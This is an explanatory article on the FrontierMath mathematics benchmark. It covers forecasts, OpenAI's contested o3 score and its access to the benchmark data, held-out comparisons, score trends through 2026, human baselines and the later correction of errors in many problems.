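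Borcherds had guessed that AI would need about ten years for mathematical research alone, but half of the survey's participants expected it to overtake people at all cognitive work in about five. A sample like this can't show what AI researchers in general expected, let alone what mathematicians expected.

### Why forecasters expected more than the mathematicians

The forecasts disagree most about the 85% threshold. To pass it, a model must solve at least 40% of the research-level problems, and more if it misses any of the easier ones. Traders gave this a 62% chance of happening before 2028, which conflicts with Tao's "several years at least" unless "several" meant three or fewer.

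Errors in the benchmark made the 85% threshold harder to reach, because a model can't get credit for a problem whose reference answer is wrong. Epoch's early estimate was that about 5% of the problems contained errors, so a model would need to solve about 90% of the sound ones to score 85% overall. A commenter on the before-2027 market who used this estimate called that "basically expert level". Traders who knew this and still paid 30 cents on the dollar for 2027 expected very fast progress.

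Models had mastered GSM8K and MATH, so forecasters who saw FrontierMath as the next test in that series had some reason to expect models to master it too. Epoch AI reports that some survey participants reasoned this way about SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, arguing that scores usually approach the maximum quickly once progress reaches the steep part of the S-curve.

The argument was much weaker for FrontierMath before o3. SWE-bench Verified already stood at 55% when the survey opened, so there was an upward trend to extrapolate. FrontierMath had only one set of scores, all 2% or less, which was consistent with either a rapid rise the following year or several flat years. The S-curve calculation from Besiroglu's median works only because it uses the median as a second data point, and the median is itself a forecast.

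Survey participants seem to have allowed for this. Their median forecasts implied one-year gains of 27 to 36 percentage points on SWE-bench Verified, Cybench (cybersecurity) and OSWorld (computer use). Those who answered the FrontierMath question before o3 expected a gain of less than 22 points. The comparison is rough because the other medians include answers given after o3. Ajeya Cotra, who registered her forecasts on 13 December 2024, later found that her forecasts had been too high for nearly every benchmark in the survey except FrontierMath.

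Self-selection probably explains more of the optimism. People who expect AI to change the world soon are more likely to follow AI Digest, open a market on a mathematics benchmark or trade on one. In the survey, participants who expected High-Level Machine Intelligence before 2030 tended to give higher FrontierMath forecasts than the rest, which is some direct evidence that such beliefs affected the numbers. The optimists weren't necessarily wrong, since people who follow AI closely may also know more about it, and Gowers had recently underestimated the technology.

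Thin trading makes prices noisy, but it gives no particular reason for them to be too high. Manifold says that its forecasts are on average within 4 percentage points of the true probability, but an average over many markets can hide large errors in a few small ones. *Are Manifold prediction markets well-calibrated?* excluded about a third of the resolved yes-or-no markets it checked because they had lasted less than a week or had fewer than three traders. The main FrontierMath markets easily meet both requirements, but they still contradicted one another by 9 to 20 points.

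Not all forecasters expected such high scores. When Manifold set up its market to match the survey question, it divided scores up to 30% into narrow ranges and put everything from 30% to 100% into one, which makes sense only if most of the uncertainty lies below 30%. By January 2025 traders had given the top range an 89% probability, which made the market nearly useless for telling a forecast of 35% from one of 90%. Manifold opened a replacement with finer ranges, explaining that AI had "already exceeded expectations in this benchmark".

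## What did o3's 25% in December 2024 show?

o3's score showed that an OpenAI system could solve about a quarter of the FrontierMath problems then available, probably with a very large amount of computation. It did not show how many research-level problems the system could solve, or that people would get the same performance from the o3 that OpenAI later released. OpenAI had also funded the benchmark and had most of the solutions. Tests of its later models on held-out problems give little sign that this access raised their scores, but they can't rule it out.

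### The announcement

OpenAI announced o3 on 20 December 2024, six weeks after FrontierMath's launch. OpenAI's chart showed o3 scoring 25.2% and the previous best model scoring 2.0%, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. Willison (2024) noted in *Live blog*, written during the broadcast, that OpenAI called the results "early evals" and offered access to o3 only to safety researchers.

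The score almost exactly matched Besiroglu's median forecast for the end of 2025, so o3 reached it about a year early. Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, was shocked too. He expected a model with that score to easily win a gold medal at the IMO.

Some of the jump from 2% to 25% may come from looser test conditions, as Poiroux had predicted in November. OpenAI ran the o3 test itself, on 180 problems and apparently with far more computation than Epoch had allowed the models tested at launch. Without a run of o3 under the launch settings, it is impossible to tell how much of the 23-point gain came from a better model and how much from the looser conditions.

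OpenAI disclosed little about the computation behind its two figures for o3, about 8% and about 25%. Second Thoughts' *LLMs Fight With Both Hands Tied Behind Their Back* attributes them to low-compute and high-compute modes. Its author's understanding, which OpenAI had not confirmed, was that o3 made six attempts per problem in the low-compute mode and tried to pick the best, and that it made 1,000 attempts in the high-compute mode.

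If the figure of 1,000 attempts is right, the meaning of o3's score depends on how OpenAI combined them. It could have counted a problem as solved if any attempt was right (pass@1000). With so many tries, the guessproof rule would then give almost no protection against lucky guesses.

The other possibility is that the system submitted a single answer, for example the one it reached most often. Such majority voting suits FrontierMath well. A model that solves a problem in only 5% of its attempts will reach the right answer about 50 times in 1,000 attempts, while its wrong answers may be scattered over hundreds of different large numbers. The right answer then wins the vote even though most attempts fail. Voting fails when many attempts make the same mistake, such as answering 5¹⁸ + 1 in the finite-field sample.

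Glazer later listed majority voting as one possible explanation for OpenAI's high scores. OpenAI used this method on the AIME, an American school math competition, and showed the results of 64-attempt votes in its launch post for o3-mini (OpenAI, 2025).

### Which problems o3 solved

About 25% of FrontierMath's problems were at olympiad or undergraduate level, so o3 could have scored 25% without solving any of the research-level problems that Tao and Gowers had discussed. OpenAI's chart did not break the score down by tier.

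Six weeks later, OpenAI reported that o3-mini, a smaller and cheaper model, had solved over 32% of all the problems on the first attempt, including over 28% of those in Tier 3, the hardest tier. The model ran at high reasoning effort with a Python tool. If Tier 3 made up a quarter of the 180 problems, o3-mini solved about 13 research-level problems. OpenAI called the numbers provisional, but they suggest that a model could solve some of the hardest problems within three months of FrontierMath's launch.

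In Epoch's own test at medium effort, o3-mini did much better on Tier 1 than on Tiers 2 and 3, which differs from the pattern in OpenAI's run. Both results could be correct if the extra computation OpenAI used helped mostly with the harder problems.

OpenAI's scores may also be nearly level because the tiers describe difficulty for people. A problem can belong to Tier 3 because few people know the theorem it needs, and a model trained on the relevant papers may need only routine steps for the rest. Solving such a problem is then weaker evidence of research ability for a model than for a graduate student.

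### Why Epoch measured lower scores

When Epoch tested OpenAI's models itself, it got less than half of OpenAI's headline scores. It measured 11% for o3-mini at high effort in early 2025. OpenAI released o3 in April, and Epoch's first published result for it was about 10%, according to Crouse (2025) in TechRepublic. In the same results, o4-mini, a newer small model, scored between 15% and 19%, and o3-mini also scored higher than o3.

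| Model | Tester | Date | Problems | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3, preview | OpenAI | December 2024 | 180 | 25.2% |
| o3-mini, high effort | OpenAI | January 2025 | 180 | Over 32% |
| o3-mini, high effort | Epoch | Early 2025 | 290 | 11% |
| o3, as released | Epoch | April 2025 | 290 | About 10% |

Epoch AI suggested that OpenAI might have used a more powerful scaffold, more computation or a different set of problems, but it could not say how much each contributed.

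The difference in problem sets can't explain the whole gap for o3-mini. OpenAI's 32% means the model solved about 58 of 180 problems. Suppose that Epoch's later set of 290 kept all 180 except up to ten that Epoch made public, and that o3-mini failed every added problem, though there is no reason to think it would. It would still have solved at least 48 of 290, or 17%, but Epoch measured 11%.

A simpler explanation for the o3 released in April is that it was a different model from the one OpenAI had previewed in December. OpenAI told this to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a visual puzzle test called ARC-AGI. OpenAI had tuned the released model for chat and other products, and did not offer users as much computation as it used for the preview.

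The foundation tested both the preview and the released o3, so a change of tester doesn't explain the difference in their scores. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports that the preview scored 76% on the first version of the test with limited computation and 88% with the limits lifted. The released o3 scored 53% at medium effort. Seven of its 100 answers never arrived and were counted as wrong, but it would have scored only 60% if all seven had been correct. At high effort, too few answers arrived for a reliable score.

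OpenAI's o3-mini figures point to computation or the scaffold as the explanation. Without tools, the model scored 10% or less by OpenAI's lower figure, close to Epoch's 11%, and 20% with eight tries at each problem. Access to Python can't fully explain the rise to 32%, because Epoch's scaffold also let models run Python.

Glazer had read o3-mini's written reasoning from the high-scoring run. It was extremely long, and in it the model challenged its own reasoning, caught mistakes and backtracked until it found a solution it was confident in. Tao had said AI models were bad at learning from failed attempts, and this was an early sign that reinforcement learning had reduced that weakness. Epoch had mentioned this possibility at the launch.

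More computation doesn't always help this much. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025) includes a test of OpenAI's later model GPT-5 under two token limits. The model scored 25% with the usual limit of 100,000 tokens and 29% with a limit of 1,000,000. The gain was small partly because GPT-5 had exceeded the lower limit on only 3% of problems.

Repeated attempts helped GPT-5 more, but with diminishing returns. The share of problems it solved at least once rose from 29% in one run to 35% in two, 43% in eight and 46% in 32. Doubling the runs from 16 to 32 added only 1.5 points. GPT-5's score over 32 runs was 1.6 times its score in one, while OpenAI's figure for o3-mini was about three times Epoch's, so the way o3-mini used its computation probably mattered as well as the amount.

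### What the score implied about other mathematics

David Matolcsi, a former IMO medallist, argued in early 2025 that people had read far too much into o3's 25%. o3 was not yet available to the public, but o3-mini was, and it had scored 32% in OpenAI's tests. If these scores meant what Glazer had first thought, o3-mini should have been excellent at olympiad problems.

As far as Matolcsi knew, the model could not solve a single recent IMO problem. Matolcsi also tried it on problems from KöMaL, a monthly Hungarian competition for school students, and judged it about as good as the country's best eighth grader, who would be about 14.

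In one of these problems, a grasshopper jumps among the positive whole numbers, landing on each exactly once, and the solver must decide whether its jump lengths can also include every positive whole number exactly once. They can, and a short construction proves it. The grasshopper first jumps far away, into numbers it has not visited. From there it either makes a jump of the smallest length it has not yet used or jumps back to the smallest number it has not yet visited. Alternating between these two moves eventually covers every number and every length. o3-mini consistently gave the wrong answer, although several school students solved the problem.

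FrontierMath could not include this problem, because anyone has an even chance of guessing a yes-or-no answer. Matolcsi thought that this kind of restriction explained most of the discrepancy. Problems with numerical answers tend to reward knowledge and accurate calculation, and Matolcsi had found when helping to select competition problems that creative ones are surprisingly hard to write in this format. Because o3-mini scored similarly on Tier 3 and on the whole test, Matolcsi also suspected that it had solved the problems in each tier that happened to need few ideas.

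Glazer replied that Matolcsi had tested a much weaker setup than OpenAI had. Epoch was fairly sure that the public had no way to get the high-scoring performance from o3-mini, and 11% was closer to what users could get. Matolcsi accepted this as an interesting update, particularly the evidence that the model could correct itself when given longer to reason. But OpenAI's score was still hard to interpret, because nobody else could use its setup or read the problems. Glazer agreed that secrecy made the results harder for the public to understand, and suggested releasing new problems each month after testing the models on them.

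Other tests of written proofs supported Matolcsi's view of the publicly available models. In March 2025, experts marked six leading models' answers to that year's USA Mathematical Olympiad, and no model, including o3-mini, scored above 5%. Kevin Buzzard had taken mastery of FrontierMath as a sign that AI could replace mathematicians. On 1 April 2025, in the Lean community's *Zulip Chat Archive* (2025), he called language models' December answers to problems from the Putnam, a North American undergraduate contest, "abysmal". Buzzard thought further progress would need a trusted verifier, such as software that checks each step of a proof. He also repeated the mathematician Daniel Litt's point that guessing the right number can be much easier than proving that it is right.

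Glazer's expectation of an IMO gold medal came true in July 2025, seven months after o3's announcement. Newer, experimental language models from Google and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems, just enough for gold. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) calls this weak evidence of new ability, because the five were no harder than problems AI systems could already solve. A FrontierMath score of 25% was a poor guide to how well the models of early 2025 wrote proofs, but the gap between finding answers and proving them narrowed quickly.

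### OpenAI's role in the benchmark

OpenAI's involvement in FrontierMath became public on the day it announced o3. Epoch added a line to the benchmark's paper thanking OpenAI for its support, without saying what the support was. In January 2025, according to Fortune (2025), a contractor for Epoch complained on LessWrong that the mathematicians writing the problems had not known about OpenAI's involvement. Epoch had asked them to keep the problems secret, even to the point of avoiding email and online editors, and many assumed that no AI company would have access.

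Epoch AI then published a full account, *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. OpenAI had commissioned and owned the 300 problems. It had the statements and solutions, except that Epoch was preparing a set of 50 problems whose solutions it would withhold from OpenAI. Epoch could test any company's models and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else. Nat Friedman, a technology investor, had funded an earlier pilot.

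Besiroglu apologised and said the contract had prevented Epoch AI from naming OpenAI until around the time of o3's launch. He wrote that Epoch "should have pushed harder for the ability to be transparent", especially with the mathematicians. But Epoch acknowledged that the contract had always allowed it to tell contributors that an AI company was paying for the work. It had told some of them, but not systematically. Epoch promised to tell future contributors, before they took part, who was funding a project and who would have access to the data.

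Besiroglu also said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train models on the problems. Critics wanted the promise in writing, and one contributor doubted that anyone could check whether OpenAI kept it. Critics also pointed out that a company can benefit from a test without training on it, by trying many versions of a model and keeping whichever scores best. OpenAI denied using FrontierMath data to guide the development of o1 or o3.

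Testing several versions of a model and reporting the best score can inflate the result through luck, but this could not turn 2% into 25%. On 180 problems, a score near 25% has a standard error of about 3 points. If a company tests twenty equally able versions and reports the best, chance alone raises the reported score by roughly 6 points on average. Repeated testing can also help a company find changes that really improve its models. Most critics worried more about this, because they thought it would speed up AI development and give OpenAI an advantage over its competitors.

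Training on the solutions could have a much larger effect. But a model that had memorised most of the answers would probably have scored well above 25%, and it would not have needed heavy computation. The difference between o3's lower and higher scores looks more like the result of long searches than of recall.

Glazer believed that OpenAI had reported the score accurately, but said in a comment quoted by The Decoder that Epoch "can't vouch for it" without an independent test. Epoch planned to test o3 on held-out problems to which OpenAI had "zero prior exposure", and Glazer predicted that the result would be "airtight", as Roger Montti of Search Engine Journal reported. A timeline by bruce, a user of the Effective Altruism Forum, pointed out that Besiroglu's first comments had suggested the held-out set was finished, when it was still unfinished in January 2025.

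Epoch's full account then described a weaker plan, in which OpenAI would receive the statements of the 50 held-out problems but not the solutions. The economist Paul Romer, in *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*, objected that this was no longer a test on problems that nobody at OpenAI had seen. He was right about the change, and a company with only the statements could still have its mathematicians or models work on them in advance, even if it couldn't check their answers against Epoch's.

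### Scores on held-out problems

The published comparisons between held-out problems and the rest cover OpenAI's later models, and all use the original version of the benchmark. If the two groups of problems were otherwise equally hard and access to the solutions had helped, OpenAI's models should have scored higher on the problems whose solutions the company had.

For Tiers 1–3, OpenAI had all 290 problem statements and 237 of the solutions, so the problems with withheld solutions can test only whether knowing the solutions helped. For Tier 4, it had the statements and solutions of 28 of the 48 problems. Epoch withheld both for the other 20, which meets Romer's objection.

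Epoch AI published the first of these results in October 2025, when GPT-5 Pro had solved eight Tier 4 problems, five of them held out, over two runs. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* gives the results for GPT-5.2 Pro, and Epoch AI later made the same comparison for GPT-5.4 Pro on both sets. The table's counts for GPT-5.4 Pro are calculated from the published percentages.

| Model | Set | Solved, solutions available to OpenAI | Solved, held out |
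|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Pro, two runs | Tier 4 | 3 of 28 (11%) | 5 of 20 (25%) |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | Tier 4 | 5 of 28 (18%) | 10 of 20 (50%) |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Tier 4 | 7 of 28 (25%) | 11 of 20 (55%) |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Tiers 1–3 | 123 of 237 (52%) | 22 of 53 (42%) |

All three models did better on the held-out problems in Tier 4, where the critics had feared they would do worse. Epoch AI concluded from GPT-5.2 Pro's result that there was "no evidence of over-fitting", meaning that the model did not seem to have adapted to the problems OpenAI had access to.

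The gap may be misleading. If the 15 problems GPT-5.2 Pro solved were spread randomly over the 48, a split at least this uneven would occur only about 3% of the time. The figure for GPT-5.4 Pro is about 7%, which agrees with Epoch's judgement that the difference was not statistically significant. These two results are not independent, because the models faced the same problems and probably solved many of the same ones.

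Access to a problem is unlikely to make a model worse at it, so GPT-5.4 Pro's higher score on the held-out problems is most likely due to luck or to those problems being easier. If they are easier, they could hide an advantage from access. Suppose a model with no access to any of the problems would solve 55% of the held-out group and 15% of the others. GPT-5.4 Pro's 25% on the others would then suggest that access had helped it. Scores on the same two groups for models from Google or Anthropic, which had no access to either, would show whether the held-out problems are easier.

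In Tiers 1–3, GPT-5.4 Pro scored 10 points lower on the held-out problems than on the rest, a gap in the direction critics expected. The standard error of that difference is about 8 points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 5 points higher on the held-out problems to 25 points lower. The data are compatible with OpenAI's access having given the model no advantage or a large one. If that access explained the whole gap, GPT-5.4 Pro's overall score would fall from 50% to about 42% without it.

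The errors that Epoch corrected in June 2026 add some uncertainty to all of these figures. A wrong reference answer could even favour a model that had learned it, since a model that solved the problem correctly would get no credit.

These comparisons are only indirect evidence about o3, since OpenAI may have handled the data differently for different models. Scores by other companies' models are better evidence that a model could score 25% without access to the solutions. Google had no access to the problems, and its Gemini 3 Pro scored 38% in Epoch's own test about a year after o3's announcement.

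## How did scores on Tiers 1–3 rise from 2025 to 2026?

On the original version of Tiers 1–3, the best score rose from 19% in spring 2025 to 50% in March 2026. On the corrected version, which Epoch released in June 2026, Claude Fable 5 scored 87%. Part of that 37-point increase came from the correction, which raised the scores of models that had not changed.

| Date | Model | Who ran the test | Score, original version |
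|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | o4-mini, medium effort | Epoch | 19% |
| July 2025 | ChatGPT Agent | OpenAI (Epoch graded the answers) | 27% |
| August 2025 | GPT-5, medium effort | Epoch | 25% |
| October 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | Epoch | 29% |
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | Epoch | 38% |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Thinking | OpenAI | 40.3% |
| End of 2025 | Probably GPT-5.2 | Epoch | 40.7% |
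| March 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | Epoch | 50% |

| Date | Model | Who ran the test | Score, corrected version |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2026 or later | GPT-5.2 | Epoch | About 67% |
| June 2026 | GPT-5.5 | Epoch | 85% |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | Epoch | 87% |

The 40.7% comes from Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, which uses it as the final result for AI Digest's survey question but does not name the model. The model was almost certainly GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released on 11 December 2025. GPT-5.2 Thinking scored 40.3% on OpenAI's own test, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.2 with cutting-edge math capabilities* (2025), and AIgazine reported scores above 40% at two of the model's reasoning settings.

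On 290 problems, 40.3% is 117 correct answers and 40.7% is 118. If OpenAI and Epoch used the same problems, their results differed by one answer. A year earlier, OpenAI's score for o3 was more than double the first score Epoch published for it, although Epoch later recorded a score as high as 18.7% for that model.

GPT-5.2 also helps to link the two tables. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.2* gives the model about 67% on what appears to be the corrected Tiers 1–3, so the correction seems to have added about 26 points to its score. Six months later, Fable 5 scored 20 points higher. On the original version, the best score had risen by about 22 points in the eight months from o4-mini to GPT-5.2. Progress therefore seems to have been fairly steady, at roughly three points a month. A single chart of both versions would show a sudden leap where the versions change.

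The mix of problems had also changed. When OpenAI tested o3, about a quarter of the problems were in Tier 3. In the set that Epoch fixed in February 2025 and used for all the original-version scores it ran or graded itself, 20% were in Tier 1, 40% in Tier 2 and 40% in Tier 3, according to Epoch AI's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?*. A model could score 60% on this set without solving any Tier 3 problems, so GPT-5.4 Pro's 50% does not by itself show that it could solve them. Fable 5 scored 87%, so if the correction left the mix about the same, it must have solved at least two-thirds of the Tier 3 problems.

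### Changes in how Epoch ran the test

The tenfold increase in the token budget came on 13 November 2025, five days before Google released Gemini 3 Pro. GPT-5 scored 25% before the change and 29% with the larger budget. Gemini 3 Pro's 38% is 13 points above the earlier score but only 9 above the later one.

GPT-5's score also depended on its reasoning effort. Under the old limit, it scored 27% at high effort, two points more than at medium. Epoch meant to use high effort for its later experiments with the model, but a bug in its software caused them to run at medium.

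Connection errors had a larger effect on an earlier Google model, a preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro. It scored 10% in mid-2025, but 21 of its 290 attempts never completed, and Epoch AI marked them wrong. Without those errors, the model could have scored up to 17%. Epoch later re-ran Gemini 2.5 Pro under the larger token budget without connection errors.

Epoch did not use its usual software to test every model. It ran Gemini 2.5 Deep Think by hand, and only once. Epoch AI's *Evaluating Gemini 2.5 Deep Think's math capabilities* explains that Google commissioned that work but Epoch kept editorial control. ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI system that carries out tasks on the web, could search for relevant papers during the test, while models run on Epoch's usual software could not. For DeepSeek-V3.2, a Chinese model, Epoch used an outside hosting company to keep the problems secure. The company's service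 failed so often that Epoch scored the model on a random sample of 100 problems, which makes the result less precise.

These differences are too small to explain the whole rise from 19% to 50%. But they are about as large as the gaps between neighbouring rows of the table, so the order of models with similar scores means little.

### How human teams did

In 2025 Epoch held a competition at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) to measure how well people do on FrontierMath. About forty people took part, in eight teams of four or five. All had to show exceptional mathematical ability, for example through a PhD or a very strong record in undergraduate competitions. They had four and a half hours for 23 problems. They could use the internet and write code, but could not use generative AI or contact anyone outside their team.

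AI models know something about nearly every field of mathematics, which no person does. Epoch wanted to compare reasoning more than knowledge, so it picked problems that needed less background or suited the people taking part. Seven were general problems for strong undergraduates, and the other sixteen were advanced Tier 3 problems in topology, algebraic geometry, combinatorics and number theory. Teams earned one point for each general problem they solved, two for each advanced problem, and a bonus point for each area in which they solved at least one problem. The winning team received $1,000.

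| Entrant | Share of the 23 problems solved |
|---|---|
| Average team | 19% |
| Range for most teams | 13–26% |
| o4-mini, medium effort | 22% |
| All eight teams combined | 35% |

Most teams solved between three and six problems. o4-mini solved five, each of which at least one team also solved. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro solved the same five in a preliminary test. The combined figure, which counts a problem as solved if any team got it right, is eight.

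With only 23 problems, the standard error of o4-mini's score is almost 9 points, which is too large to tell whether the model was better or worse than an average team. Epoch AI called the two roughly equal.

Human performance on the full benchmark is harder to estimate. Epoch put human performance in the competition at 20–30%, between the teams' average and their combined score. The average is probably too low because no team had an expert in all four advanced areas, and the combined score is probably too high because people got up to eight attempts at a problem and the model got only one.

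Tier 3 problems also made up 70% of the competition, compared with 40% of the full benchmark. Epoch tried to adjust for this by calculating the teams' scores for each tier and weighting them by the full benchmark's mix of tiers. This raised the average score to about 30% and the combined score to 52%. Epoch suggested a human baseline of 30–50%.

The same adjustment works badly for o4-mini, though, and Epoch itself doubted the method. The adjustment predicts a score of 37% on the full benchmark, but Epoch had measured 19%. The easier problems in the competition may have been unusually easy for their tiers. If the adjustment inflates human scores by the same proportion, the corrected human baseline is about 15–27%.

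Time is probably the most important limit. A team of five had 22.5 person-hours for 23 problems, or just under one hour each, while Epoch says that a typical FrontierMath problem takes a specialist hours or days. Participants who answered a survey afterwards had spent about 40 minutes on average on their favourite problem. o4-mini needed 5 to 20 minutes per problem, and some evidence from machine-learning tasks suggests that people gain more from extra time than AI models do. The competition measured what talented mathematicians can do in an afternoon, mostly outside their specialisms, rather than what the right specialist could do in a week.

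Epoch AI expected models to clearly pass the 30–50% range by the end of 2025, but the year's best score was 41%. GPT-5.4 Pro reached the top of the range in March 2026.

### How many problems any model had ever solved

In October 2025, when the best score in a single run was 29%, Epoch AI counted the problems that models had solved at least once. It pooled 127 runs, including 32 of GPT-5, 16 of ChatGPT Agent and 52 of various models from its public results. Across these runs, models had solved 165 of the 290 problems, or 57%.

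Lucky guesses should not have inflated this count much, because the answers are hard to guess. If a model solves a problem once in thirty tries, it can sometimes find the right ideas. A slightly better model may solve that problem most of the time, so the count gives some idea of where single-run scores could go next.

Earlier work on other tests had suggested that pass@k grows in proportion to the logarithm of k, so each doubling of the number of attempts would add the same number of newly solved problems. This happens when a test has problems at every level of difficulty for the model. Suppose a model has a 1 in 10 chance of solving each of ten problems, a 1 in 100 chance for another ten, a 1 in 1,000 chance for ten more, and so on. The model will solve most of the first group in ten attempts, most of the second in a hundred, and most of the third in a thousand. With enough attempts, it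 would solve every problem.

FrontierMath did not follow this pattern. Each doubling added fewer problems than the last, for both of the models that Epoch studied in detail.

| Runs | GPT-5, solved at least once | Gain from doubling, in points | ChatGPT Agent, solved at least once | Gain from doubling, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29% | | 27% | |
| 2 | 35% | 5.4 | 34% | 6.9 |
| 4 | 39% | 4.5 | 40% | 5.9 |
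| 8 | 43% | 3.3 | 45% | 4.8 |
| 16 | 45% | 2.1 | 49% | 4.0 |
| 32 | 46% | 1.5 | | |

The gain shrank by about one point with each doubling of the number of runs. If that continued, GPT-5 would gain another half point at 64 runs and then nothing, so Epoch estimated that it would never get past 50%. ChatGPT Agent would gain about 3, 2 and 1 points from its next three doublings, taking it from 49% to about 55%.

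Epoch checked the GPT-5 estimate by randomly choosing ten problems that no model had solved and giving GPT-5 another 100 attempts at each. GPT-5 solved none of them. This makes it unlikely that GPT-5 could solve many of the unsolved problems with more attempts, but it doesn't show that GPT-5 had no chance. A model with a 2% chance of solving a problem on each attempt would still fail all 132 attempts about 7% of the time.

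To estimate the overall ceiling, Epoch started from the 57% of problems that models had already solved. It added 7 points for further runs of GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, assuming that the two would solve different problems. It had no good way to estimate what the remaining models would add, so it allowed them 6 points, the same as for ChatGPT Agent, which brought the total to 70%. Both assumptions raise the total, so Epoch concluded that the models of the time could solve less than 70% of the problems.

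The models solved many of the same problems. Runs from at least two of Epoch's six groups had solved 140 of the 165 problems. The 32 GPT-5 runs solved only one problem that nothing else had solved, while ChatGPT Agent solved 14. Epoch thought this was probably because of web search, since some FrontierMath problems depend on adapting an obscure result from the literature. Access to a search tool may therefore have mattered more than which company trained the model.

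The estimate applied only to models that existed in October 2025, and small improvements can let a model solve many more problems. Epoch gave the example of a problem that takes ten steps, each of which the model gets right half the time. The chance of getting all ten right is 0.5¹⁰, or about 1 in 1,000, so the model would need about 700 attempts to have an even chance of solving it at least once. If a later model gets each step right 80% of the time, its chance is 0.8¹⁰, or about 1 in 9. At 90%, it is more than 1 in 3. A problem that one model fails in all 32 runs can therefore be one that a later model solves regularly, only because it makes fewer mistakes.

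Errors in the problems also limited how high models could score. Epoch had allowed for errors in 10% of the problems, which left about 20% that it thought were sound but too hard for the models. The June 2026 correction affected four times as many problems as Epoch had allowed for, so some of that 20% probably just had wrong answers in the answer key.

### Better reliability or new problems

Epoch AI had separately projected that the best score would reach 70% in the first half of 2026. This seemed plausible given the count of solved problems, because models would get most of the way there if they could reliably solve every problem they had already solved once. Epoch proposed checking whether later gains came from problems on the solved list, which would mean better reliability, or from newly solved problems, which would be a more meaningful advance in ability.

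GPT-5.4 Pro solved 145 problems (50%) in March 2026, 20 fewer than the 165 that earlier models had solved between them. Better reliability alone could therefore explain all the progress on the original version up to that point, although GPT-5.4 Pro may well have solved some new problems too.

It can't explain the scores on the corrected version. Fable 5's 87% is about 248 of 285 problems, so it must have solved at least 83 that weren't among the 165 on the October list. Earlier models may have answered some of these correctly without getting credit. GPT-5.2's jump to about 67% suggests that this happened often, but Fable 5 still solved nearly 60 more problems than GPT-5.2 did on the same version.

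Fable 5's lead over GPT-5.5 is only about six problems, too few to show that it was better at mathematics. But even a small lead was a large change for Anthropic, whose Claude Opus 4.5 from November 2025 had scored 34% in the comparison where GPT-5.2 scored 67%. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *AI in math* noted that Claude models still tended to be weaker at mathematics than their general ability suggested, though the gap had almost closed for the two most recent ones.

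By autumn 2026 OpenAI had retaken the lead in mathematics on a broader measure, Epoch's mathematics index, which combines several tests into one score. Barry and Lee (2026) reported in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 on the index in September. On the general Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines tests in the same way, Astra scored 166, two points more than Claude Fable 5.1 and four more than GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI featured Astra's Tier 4 score at its launch. Tiers 1–3 had little room left to separate the newest models, since Fable 5 had failed only about 37 of the problems in June.

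## How did errors in 42% of the problems affect the scores?

The errors cut scores on Tiers 1–3 by about two-fifths, judging by GPT-5.2, which scored about 41% on the original version and about 67% on the corrected one. They are probably also the main reason models seemed to be nearing a ceiling in late 2025. The ranking of the models changed little after the corrections.

### How the estimate grew

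For the first eighteen months, Epoch thought that no more than a tenth of the problems contained errors.

| Date | Share of problems with errors | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | About 5% | Second reviews of a random subsample |
| October 2025 | 7% | Epoch's later statement of its launch estimate |
| October 2025 | 10% | A cautious allowance for a calculation |
| May 2026 | About a third | Flags from an AI-assisted review |
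| June 2026 | 42% | Problems corrected or removed after human review |

Epoch AI used the 7% and 10% figures, which do not come from new checks, in its October 2025 study of how many problems any model had ever solved. At that time it knew of uncorrected errors in only 2% of the problems, because it collected errors as it found them.

At launch, Epoch AI said it was expanding its expert reviews and a programme that rewards people for finding errors. But most of the problems were secret, so few people could check them.

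Bad luck in choosing the subsample can't explain such a low estimate. If 42% of the problems had errors and reviewers caught every one, a random sample of 20 would contain at most one flawed problem only about 3 times in 10,000. The problems added after launch can't explain it either. If only 5% of the 180 problems OpenAI tested o3 on had errors, then 119 of the 120 added later to Tiers 1–3 must have had them.

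The second reviewers must therefore have missed most of the errors, perhaps seven out of eight, probably because checking one of these problems properly means solving it. A reviewer who only reads the author's solution can easily accept a plausible but wrong step.

In early 2025, David Matolcsi warned in *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* that Epoch's first public sample, a number theory problem related to Artin's primitive root conjecture, contained a formula that made no sense. Matolcsi wrote that spotting this took five minutes, although the problem had been public for four months, and concluded that few mathematicians had studied even the public samples closely.

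The problem's author agreed that the formula was nonsense, and Epoch fixed it. But the author thought calling the whole problem nonsense went too far, because models had reportedly tried approaches that gave approximately correct answers, apparently after inferring the intended meaning from the context.

### What counted as an error

Epoch AI counted a problem as erroneous if its statement was fatally ambiguous, or if its answer key or answer-checking script was wrong. Any of these errors can make a model lose the point even when its mathematics is correct.

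If the finite-field sample's author had trusted the simple pattern and entered 5¹⁸ + 1 in the key, a model that used the Weil conjectures correctly would have received no credit for submitting 3,814,708,984,376. A model that made the author's mistake would have received full credit.

Epoch AI described three real cases in January 2026. One was a public sample problem labelled PLD1, whose statement contained an error. Several models had answered 281718171540, which was correct for the problem as written, but they had received no credit. Epoch fixed the statement but did not change the old scores, because it uses the public problems only as illustrations.

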